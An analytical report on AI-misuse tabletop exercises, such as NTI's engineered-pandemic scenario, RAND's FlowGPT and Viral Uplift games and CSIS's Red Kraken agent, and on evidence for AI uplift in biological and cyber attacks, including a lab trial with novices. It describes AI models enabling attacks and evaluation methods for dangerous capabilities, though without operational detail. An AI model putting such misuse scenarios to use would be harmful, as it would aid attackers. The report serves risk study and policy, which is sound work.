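# Stated AI Capabilities in Misuse Exercises and the Disputed Evidence of Uplift

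## What is a capability inject, and what does "uplift" mean?

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people play decision-makers responding to a scripted crisis. Governments and companies have long used them to rehearse their responses to floods, epidemics and computer break-ins. More recently, some organisers, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the research institute RAND, have written exercises in which someone misuses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The players decide whether to withdraw the system, whom to warn and when to bring in the government.

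A misuse exercise has to tell its players what the AI system can do, and organisers often state as fact that the model can enable the attack. Experts disagree about the evidence for such claims, more so for biology than for cyberattacks. They disagree partly because "the model can enable an attack" can mean at least five different things, each of which would need its own evidence.

### How an exercise runs

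The US government's general guidance on exercises is *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a doctrine from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Under it, planners first choose their objectives, then write a scenario, an outline of simulated events, that gives players the chance to meet those objectives. A team that wants to see how a company tells the government about a dangerous model therefore writes such a model into the scenario.

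The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which publishes ready-made exercises, describes how to plan and run one in its *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2021). Planning starts at least three months ahead, and the planners do not play. The exercise takes about four hours and consists of a short briefing, three turns of roughly an hour each (CISA calls them modules), and a closing discussion of what went well and badly. A facilitator opens each turn with news of the crisis, asks the players what they would do, and keeps them on the subject, while evaluators take notes.

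These pieces of news are called injects. HSEEP uses that word for exercises in which people respond in real time, but CISA applies it to tabletop discussions too. Injects can be plain, as in CISA's (2024) manual for the information technology sector. On day 20, the players' company sends its customers a software update. On day 30, an employee notices a lot of data leaving for an unknown address abroad. On day 31, customers report thefts. The players can discuss whom they would call without any technical knowledge of the attack.

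A capability inject is an inject about what an AI system can do or has done. A confirmed-capability inject states as fact that the system can enable or has enabled a serious attack. A disputed-evidence inject gives players conflicting or incomplete evidence and leaves the judgement to them.

After the exercise, the organisers write an after-action report on what happened and what they found. On CISA's timetable, a draft is ready within three to four weeks, and a meeting is held about two weeks later to seek consensus on strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions. The report is based on what players said and decided, so it can show that a company had no plan for warning the government. Because the planners wrote the model's dangerous capabilities into the scenario, the report is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

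### Why players accept the scenario

Players in an exercise agree to accept the scenario as given. HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020), a template that organisers complete and give to every participant, includes the assumption that "the exercise scenario is plausible and events occur as they are presented". The slides in CISA's *Exercise Briefing* (2020) repeat this almost word for word and add that there are no hidden agendas or trick questions. Another version of the HSEEP template states more firmly that participants "should accept" that artificialities are part of any exercise, and should not let them get in the way of taking part.

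The official reasons are that time is short, logistics are limited, and the exercise has objectives to reach. *Who Needs to be at the Table*, a guide from the consultancy NRI, says the purpose is to see how an organisation decides under pressure, and that a facilitator who hears "this would never happen" should ask what the players' role would require if it were happening now. Organisers who run the same game several times also want the groups to be comparable, so the Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview* has facilitators read from a script. With AI misuse, another reason is probably that a serious argument about whether the attack would work would soon require details that nobody should share with the room.

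All of this is sensible, but the convention covers only events. If an inject reports that a hospital's computers are down, the players accept that they are down, but they need not accept anyone's explanation of why. The opening alert in CISA's own manual, for example, links the break-ins to state-sponsored attackers but describes their purpose only as what "is believed to be" a campaign. CISA's *Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise Tips* also allows facilitators to give out information that seems to contradict established facts. An organiser can therefore keep the convention and still give players two expert reports that disagree. The players accept that both reports arrived, but have to work out which one to believe.

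### What "uplift" means

Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define "harmful capability uplift" in nearly the same way, as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. When the outcome is simply success or failure, it is a difference between two probabilities:

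uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success with other resources only)

In a hypothetical example, if 15 people in 100 finish a task with the model and 10 in 100 finish it with textbooks and a search engine, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Because uplift is measured against the second group, a model can contain a great deal of information about a subject and still give no uplift if the same information is available in a library.

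*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several leading organisations define "uplift" and finds that the definitions conflict. A RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from AI access, harmful or not. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the word to mean help to bad actors with real-world harmful tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it has meant the improvement of one model version over another. Two players in the same exercise could therefore reasonably interpret "significant uplift" differently.

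Evidence about dangerous capability comes mainly from uplift studies, capability evaluations and reports of real misuse.

An *uplift study* compares people who have AI access with similar people who do not, usually by assigning them at random. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. Seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse, and three were never likely to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Keeping the control group away from AI is also getting harder. That group normally has ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological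 evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home. Either would tend to make a real uplift look smaller.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, by itself or when questioned, with no human comparison group. The simplest kind is a set of short questions, each with one right answer. AISI, the UK institute, considers such questions a good measure of what a system knows but an insufficient measure of how much it helps. It calls uplift studies the gold standard, though slow and expensive, and has designed longer tasks that test whether a model can give useful instructions. A capability evaluation covers only the second of the three conditions in the design that Vaccaro and colleagues favour, which a review on PREreview summarises as the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

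A *report of real misuse* describes something an attacker did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes growing evidence of this kind for cyberattacks, drawn from AI companies' own security analyses. Misuse reports are more realistic than any trial can be, but they have no control group. They omit attackers who succeeded without the model and those who tried it and failed.

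For biological weapons, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices. That uncertainty may well be a good reason for safeguards, but a scenario writer who turns it into "the model can help novices" is making a stronger claim.

### Five claims in one sentence

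"The model can enable an attack" may mean any of the following, or several at once:

- *Knowledge*: the model has the information or skill that the attack requires.
- *Improvement*: a person does better at the task with the model than without it.
- *Completion*: an attacker of the kind that worries the players could finish the whole task with it.
- *Use*: an attacker did use it.
- *Dependence*: the attack would have failed without it.

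A capability evaluation is enough to show what a model knows. Showing that the model improves people's performance requires an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who don't. Even a good study's results apply to a particular model version, task and group of participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against reading a single study as evidence about AI in general.

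A trial may show that a model helps beginners finish one step of an attack faster, even though the attack still fails at another step. For this reason, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly produce more successful attacks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most uplift studies to recruit college students, who are not the attackers people worry about. To account for a determined attacker who keeps trying, it proposes a rule of thumb. If the attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have at least 100 people, so that the trial can catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. Even then, if each participant independently has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 will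 have no successes in about 37% of trials (0.99 to the power of 100).

Completion is easier to test when the model can do most of the work itself, because the attacker's skill then matters less. A tester can run a model on a practice network and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can run the equivalent test with a pathogen, which explains some of the difference between the cyber and biological evidence.

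Whether someone used a model is a question for investigators, who can check account records, seized computers and saved conversations. The developer of a hosted model may have the records, but the developer of an open-weight model generally will not, because anyone can download the model's files and run them.

Dependence is the hardest to show because no one can observe the same attack without the model. In the invented trial described earlier, 15 in 100 people succeed with the model and 10 in 100 without it. If the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then 10 of the 15 would have succeeded anyway, and the model made the difference in one success out of three. So even when a trial has measured a clear uplift and investigators have proved that the attacker used the model, the odds in this example are two to one against dependence. Shifting those odds would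 require evidence specific to the case, such as a record of the same attacker failing repeatedly before getting access.

One of the five claims can be true even if the one before it is false. An expert could complete an attack with a model that gives no improvement, since the expert could also complete it without the model. A criminal might use a model only to correct the spelling in a ransom note.

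### One inject, three versions

Suppose the players run a company that makes a model called Larch. The inject opens with an event that nobody at the table disputes:

> Day 3, 9 a.m. An intruder has locked the scheduling system of a regional hospital group. Four hospitals have postponed surgery.

The confirmed version continues:

> Investigators have confirmed that the intruder used Larch, and that Larch enabled the attack.

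The version with probabilities continues:

> Investigators think there is a 70% chance that the intruder used Larch, and a 40% chance that the intruder both used it and would have failed without it.

The disputed version continues:

> A security firm working for the hospitals reports that the intruder could not have succeeded without Larch. Your security team agrees that the intruder used Larch, but found only requests that other tools would have met just as well. Before release, Larch completed two of three similar break-ins on a practice network with no defenders. Nobody has compared people who have Larch with people who do not.

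| Claim | Confirmed | With probabilities | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | At least 40% likely | Yes, from the test before release |
| Improvement | Yes, for this intruder | At least 40% likely, for this intruder | Open: the two teams disagree, and no trial exists |
| Completion | Only for this intruder, of unknown skill | At least 70% likely, for this intruder only | Only for this intruder, of unknown skill |
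| Use | Yes | 70% likely | Yes: both teams agree |
| Dependence | Unclear | 40% likely | Open: the two teams disagree |

The confirmed version is ambiguous. "Enabled" can mean "helped" or "made possible", and only the second meaning establishes that the attack depended on Larch. Players who read the word differently will disagree about what to do without noticing why. Organisers can fix this by adding "Without Larch the attack would have failed", which they can stipulate even though no investigator could prove it. Adding a probability, as in "It is 70% likely that Larch enabled the attack", does not by itself make the claim clear, so the version above gives separate figures for use and dependence. The "at least" entries in the table follow from those two figures, because if the intruder needed Larch, then Larch had useful knowledge and improved the intruder's chances.

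None of the three versions includes the intruder's skill level. That may be the most important gap for players considering a deployment halt (a decision to withhold, withdraw or restrict the model), because a halt can only prevent future attacks. They would want to know whether the next person, perhaps someone with no training, could do the same with Larch but not without it. Whether this intruder used or depended on Larch concerns the attack that has already happened, and bears more on what the company owes the hospitals and the police.

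The disputed version takes the longest to read, and players may argue over its two accounts. In a one-hour turn, weighing the evidence leaves them less time to decide what to do about it.

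## What have AI misuse exercises told their players, and what did players recommend?

Organisers of real exercises rarely separate the five claims as the Larch injects do. They usually tell players that someone used AI to make a weapon or carry out an attack, then ask what governments should do. How much the AI helped tends to remain unresolved. Players in one series of exercises disagreed about it, and players in another had no independent way to find out.

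### Two engineered pandemics in Munich

Twenty-four senior people from governments, companies, universities and health bodies played through an outbreak of a new respiratory disease in February 2024, alongside the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The organisers were FP Analytics, a research group owned by the publisher of *Foreign Policy* magazine, and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development. Each pair of players represented a government or an organisation, such as Kenya, the World Health Organization (WHO) or a fictional coalition for the responsible use of AI.

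According to FP Analytics' *Fighting 'Smart' Pandemics* (2024), players learned in the opening turn that the virus had mutated in unexpected ways and that some scientists suspected engineering. They spent the turn on vaccines, protective equipment and false rumours. The next turn was set seven months later, after an anarchist group had claimed responsibility. Intelligence agencies had found that the anarchists used AI tools to design and produce the virus. The group had also won over some disaffected scientists and robbed a high-security laboratory of equipment and supplies. The discussion then moved to security. Several players, including the pair playing China, treated the virus as a weapon of mass destruction, and the pair playing the UN's disarmament office opened a bioweapons investigation.

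The inject gave the attackers scientists, laboratory equipment and AI together, so players could not tell which of the three had mattered most. FP Analytics, citing early research by OpenAI and RAND, judged that chatbots offered only limited help with a biological attack. It worried more, over the longer term, about biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to make predictions about living systems or design parts of them. Most of these tools were not public or were hard to use without deep expertise. The scenario therefore went beyond the evidence its organisers cited, which is reasonable enough for a story that began 22 months in the future.

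A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, held its own exercise at the same conference. The 14 participants included a Harvard professor of government, the director of a German military microbiology institute, the deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and two people from Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA. The scenario was again a pandemic, this time over three turns. Severance, O’Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe the part that AI played in it with growing confidence:

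- In turn 1, the virus shows signs of engineering, "potentially facilitated by biological design tools".
- In turn 2, four weeks later, authorities identify the attackers as an extremist group called KILL-9. Evidence from its compound confirms that it used such tools as part of the engineering.
- In turn 3, a year later, 60 million people have died. The players become members of a commission investigating "the first pandemic caused by an AI-engineered pathogen".

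In the story, KILL-9's members engineered the virus themselves, with some help from AI. The group had plenty of money and included trained microbiologists and virologists. It obtained equipment and synthetic DNA by posing as a biotechnology startup. The investigators established that the group used AI tools, but not that it needed them. A team like that might have succeeded with older methods, perhaps more slowly or with a less dangerous virus.

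The word "potentially" in turn 1 seems to have made little difference. Signs of engineering are evidence that someone engineered the virus, but little evidence of whether they used AI. Yet the players were already discussing how design tools might have contributed and how few safeguards the tools had. Severance and colleagues mention no decision in that turn that depended on whether AI was involved.

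The organisers documented the disease much more carefully than the AI tools. They used a mathematical model of its spread, and an appendix lists the model's input values. Some come from real outbreaks or from the COVID-19 pandemic. Others, such as the 400 days before a vaccine arrives, are labelled "Scenario", meaning the organisers chose them. The account of KILL-9's work has no such list for the AI tools, so readers can't check how much time or skill the tools saved.

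### What it means to call the scenario plausible

Severance and colleagues' first finding is that the exercise's pandemic is "plausible" and deserves action soon. The key takeaway on the web page for NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* is that harmful use of these AI capabilities is a "plausible near-term risk".

Participants agreed that the threat was realistic, given both current AI capabilities and those they expected soon. They were well informed, so their judgement deserves some weight. But the attackers in the story they judged were experts. Someone could call that story plausible whether they thought AI would be decisive or thought trained virologists could almost do this without it. The participants' agreement is therefore weak evidence about uplift.

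Participants broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated people could currently make such a virus with design tools, but thought that less sophisticated people might soon be able to. Some argued that AI would leave important obstacles in place, such as getting equipment and materials and gaining the practical know-how that comes from laboratory work. One participant pointed out that states have less use for AI's help because they usually have the experts they need.

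Participants also recalled earlier attempts by terrorist groups, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. These failed mainly because the groups lacked expertise or the authorities stopped them first. Participants feared that AI, especially chatbots, might help a future group with the expertise. They may be right, but the scenario contained no example of beginners using chatbots, because KILL-9 consisted of experts with specialised design tools.

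Ernest Moniz of NTI and Wolfgang Ischinger of the Munich Security Conference's foundation, who chaired the exercise, write in their foreword that Anthropic "found" that someone with a basic technical background could use its latest model to help develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This is a stronger claim than that of Bengio and colleagues, who report only that several companies could not rule out such help.

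### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has run far more AI exercises than the Munich organisers, using a format called "The Day After". It first used the format to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how the organisation adapted the format in the 1990s to conflict over information systems, and took security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an invented crisis.

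The current version deals with crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

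An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The group then discusses courses of action that its fictional staff has prepared, and agrees on what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse. Organisers can hold back an important fact until then. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, for example, players didn't learn who was behind a cyberattack until the second turn. At the end the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their earlier choices, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

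The expert briefing lets players who doubt a claim about the AI ask about it without breaking the convention that the events are real. But one group's questions may bring out a detail that another group never hears, which makes the groups harder to compare.

Notetakers record each discussion, including needs that players only implied. RAND's analysts then look for the judgements on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the plans that someone should have written beforehand. So when an after-action report in this series lists a capability that players wanted, the analysts may have inferred it.

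Girven, who works on RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the series' first year, and the total on its web page is now in the hundreds. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues want officials to practise for some crises because they expect most US policy on advanced AI to develop in response to crises. On that view, a scenario can be useful even if the AI in it never exists.

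### A virus made by AI, and a disagreement about AI

RAND's main exercise on biological misuse is Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

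The players knew that AI could generate a dangerous virus because it had done so in the story. They still disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A force multiplier makes capable people more dangerous, whereas a game changer lets attacks succeed that would otherwise fail. This is roughly the difference between improvement and dependence in the five claims. Shenk and colleagues found that players' threat assessments and policy recommendations consistently depended on how they judged this and a few other issues.

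Another of those issues was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Shenk and colleagues list it separately, but the two issues seem closely related. If AI mainly helps people who already have some of the skills, the government can try to watch them. But if it lets almost anyone attempt an attack, there are too many people to watch, and restricting the models looks more attractive. Players could therefore agree on every event in the scenario and still recommend different policies.

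The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government would want these whichever side was right about AI uplift, and they would also help with a natural outbreak.

### Criminals with a government-backed model

RAND Europe used the same format for exercises on cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

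The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals are exploiting on a large scale for cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded its developer. The officials playing knew the misuse was happening but struggled to judge how serious it was. They debated when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis instead of a routine operational problem. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they relied on voluntary assessments from the developer, which had a stake in the results.

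A minister who has proof that criminals use FlowGPT still does not know how many attacks withdrawing it would prevent, because some criminals would carry on with other tools. Moving against the developer was also politically difficult, because it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, or at least supervised it badly, and giving up some of the benefits it had paid for.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with equivalent capabilities and few safeguards. Shamir and colleagues write that this removed the leverage the government had in the first turn. The definition of uplift shows why. If, for example, criminals succeed in 30 of every 100 attempts with FlowGPT and 10 of 100 with older tools, FlowGPT's uplift is 20 percentage points. Once criminals can do as well with the free competitor, FlowGPT's uplift falls to zero, although FlowGPT itself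 has not changed. AI as a whole still gives the criminals 20 points. Halting FlowGPT's deployment might have prevented many attacks in the first turn, but in the second it would mostly send attackers to the other model, perhaps after a delay while they set it up.

### Exercises with a state attacker

Two American exercises in 2026 featured cyberattacks by a foreign state. In both, AI's abilities were part of the set-up.

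On 27 April, the US Army brought 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to the Pentagon. According to Breaking Defense, the scenario was set in 2027, during a conflict in the Indo-Pacific. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, told reporters that the adversary was using AI to launch repeated attacks, which adapted to the Army's defences arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Pugh asked whether the Army should accept a different degree of human involvement in such a case.

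According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the exercise was meant to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. The premise that attacks come too fast for people to handle suits that purpose well, because it makes automated defence the obvious answer. Several of the companies taking part sell automated defence. If players had been able to question the speed of the attacks, they might have reached the same answer, but they would have had to justify it.

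The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran the other exercise on 21 July for members of two US House committees and describes it in *Red Kraken*. The legislators played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government.

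Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. It then added logistics software and the technology companies that connect shippers with their customers to its targets. In the last turn it attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the legislators had left undefended.

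Red Kraken chose the targets, but the token rule determined whether an attack worked. The game could therefore show legislators where their defences were weak, but not how much an AI model helps a hacker. CSIS also concludes that the agent imitated Beijing effectively, though it reports no comparison with a human expert in the same role.

### Whether to restrict the models

Players in the NTI exercise gave the most detailed views on restrictions. In the last turn, the organisers presented six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools. Players considered how effective and feasible each was and whether it would hold back useful science, then recommended adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further.

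| Option | Players' view |
|---|---|
| Managed access: users must show that they are legitimate before using the most powerful tools | Most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to slow science if done properly |
| Incentives, such as making research grants conditional on biosecurity | Favourable, especially for national governments |
| Built-in screening of a tool's outputs | Medium to high effectiveness but only medium feasibility; one player said that current tools "aren't very good" |
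| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce, but several players feared they would be for show |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided |
| Controls on the data used to train models | Least support; most players would reject them or explore them only in narrow cases |

Severance and colleagues report that no participant supported a "wait and see" approach. By the time players discussed the six options, the attackers' use of AI had been confirmed in the story and 60 million people were dead. None of the options was to wait, or to measure first how much the tools help an attacker, so the unanimity is not very surprising. Participants also stopped well short of supporting sweeping restrictions. They wanted measures aimed at the most critical steps in making a weapon, and warned that hasty measures could create a false sense of security.

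Managed access works only if someone controls who can use the tool. NTI's participants saw this as difficult because academic researchers traditionally share their tools openly. The FlowGPT officials faced a harder version of the problem, because once the open-weight competitor was available, there was no longer a single developer the government could ask to check users or withdraw the model.

In the FP Analytics exercise, the pair representing the AI coalition argued that the industry should regulate itself and that punitive rules could stifle life-saving work, noting that AI had also helped to develop the vaccine. Participants found it easier to support a safeguard outside the models. An AI system can propose a genetic sequence, but someone has to turn it into physical material, so participants called for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening, like the disease surveillance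 that RAND's players favoured, would work even against attackers who used no AI, and a government can justify it without settling how much AI helps attackers.

### Whom to warn

Disclosure received the most attention in the FlowGPT sessions. Officials found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to issue a broad warning or stay silent. A targeted warning also requires less evidence about the model. A hospital can close a vulnerability once it knows how the attackers get in, whether or not the attackers needed AI. The officials did not have enough evidence to announce publicly that FlowGPT had made cyberattacks much easier.

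The officials also discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted allies or with many countries, including potential adversaries. They wanted developers to share information with the government regularly, because during the crisis the officials knew only what the developer chose to tell them. Public funding and government contracts could give the state some leverage to obtain more.

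NTI's participants wanted a dedicated international forum where experts could assess the risks of AI in biology and agree on good practice. They were reluctant to create a new formal regime, partly because they thought existing bodies lacked the technical expertise and moved too slowly.

### When the government should act

Participants in both the NTI and FlowGPT exercises discussed thresholds for government action. Some NTI participants wanted the new forum to discuss "red lines", meaning levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention. The FlowGPT officials wanted to agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without such triggers, they had spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

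A government can base an incident threshold on things it can count, such as the number of hospitals out of action, but a red line for capability requires someone to measure what a model can do, preferably before any attack. The FlowGPT officials found that they could not measure this themselves, and one of their priorities was an independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. They also wanted systematic reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure was, to know what to protect first.

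The NTI players, whose organisers had confirmed the AI's role, asked for controls, while the FlowGPT players, who lacked good evidence of it, asked for better evidence. These different requests can't be attributed to what the players knew about the AI's role, because the exercises differed in too many other ways, including the type of attack, the players' roles and the options available to them.

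Some published recommendations did not come from players. Severance and colleagues make four, which they note participants may not share: national institutes for AI safety and security, an international platform for sharing good practice, the use of AI in biosecurity, and research on safeguards. For the platform, they suggest building support for a forum that NTI itself set up. CSIS wants Congress to fund more games with AI opponents and to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats, but does not attribute these proposals to the legislators who played.

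### Which of the five claims the organisers settled

In the table, "yes" means that the organisers presented a claim as fact. The last column has no "yes" entries. "Implied" means that the claim follows from the story but nobody stated it, and "open" means that the players disputed the claim or the story left it unresolved.

| Exercise | Knowledge | Improvement | Completion | Use | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
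| FP Analytics and CEPI, 2024 | Implied | Open | Yes, for a group with recruited scientists | Yes, from turn 2 | Open |
| NTI and the Munich Security Conference, 2025 | Implied | Open | Yes, for a group with trained virologists | Possible in turn 1, yes from turn 2 | Open |
| Viral Uplift, 2026 | Yes | Open: players differed over how much AI adds | Yes, for the makers of the virus | Yes | Open: players differed |
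| FlowGPT, 2026 | Implied, but officials could not test the model | Open | Implied, for criminals | Yes, from turn 1 | Open, and less likely for new attacks after turn 2 |
| US Army, 2026 | Implied | Implied by the speed of the attacks | Open | Yes | Open |
| Red Kraken, 2026 | Open | Open | Open: a token rule decided each attack | Only as a player in the game | Open |

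## Does AI help people make biological weapons?

The organisers in Munich and at RAND assumed in their scenarios that AI had helped people make viruses. The evidence on whether AI actually helps comes from tests and trials, and it gets weaker as the tasks get closer to laboratory work. AI models answer hard biology questions better than most specialists, and beginners who use them get several times as many answers right as beginners who don't. In the laboratory, beginners who used AI did slightly better on most steps, but no more of them finished the work. The largest such trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the success rate.

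Since nobody can test the whole process of making a biological weapon, researchers use stand-ins, such as exam questions, written plans that experts grade, and harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research non-profit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates.

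The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their study laptops. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out which procedures to follow and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The organisers chose a virus that cannot multiply by itself, which made it safer to work with. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came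 from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759. In other words, if AI made no difference at all, chance would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four. Active Site also published the success rates for each task, from which the head counts follow:

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
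|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The largest gap was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues made a number of comparisons, and some would reach significance by chance, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

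They also broke the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These are far from 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model of how far each person got gives a better summary. It puts the probability that AI helped people reach later steps at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. At 81%, the chance that AI did nothing or made things worse is still roughly one in five. Even 96% is compatible with a very small benefit, because these figures cover only whether AI helped, not how much.

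### What the trial could have missed

The planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large, but actual success rates were near 6%, which makes a sample of that size much less informative.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group, where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it:

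n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 5% to 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

A trial would therefore need about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues used a more lenient test that looks only for a benefit, which would need about 340 per group. They calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

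According to the trial's 95% confidence interval, AI could have had any effect from cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been to multiplying it by 2.6. In percentage points, the usual approximation gives a range from 9 points worse to 6 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against the jump of more than 20 points that its planners had in mind, but poor evidence against a doubling from 5% to 10%. A doubling would still matter for security because the same number of attempts would produce twice as many successful attacks, however rare success was to begin with.

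Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, which fits the step-by-step results, but the range also includes no benefit.

It is unclear whether the trial was easier or harder than a real attempt. Participants had a working, stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to arrange, and they did not have to join the steps into one process. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help.

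### Two smaller laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Their task was to make common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time.

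After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. For the people without AI, the report gives a total of three, but its counts (one at the first attempt and one at the second) add up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. The pilot showed that such a trial is possible, and its results are consistent with uplift, but they add very little to the numbers from Active Site.

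Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no sign of uplift. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, including the people who had only the internet. Tasks that nearly everyone can do without AI can't be used to measure whether AI helps.

### Answers and plans

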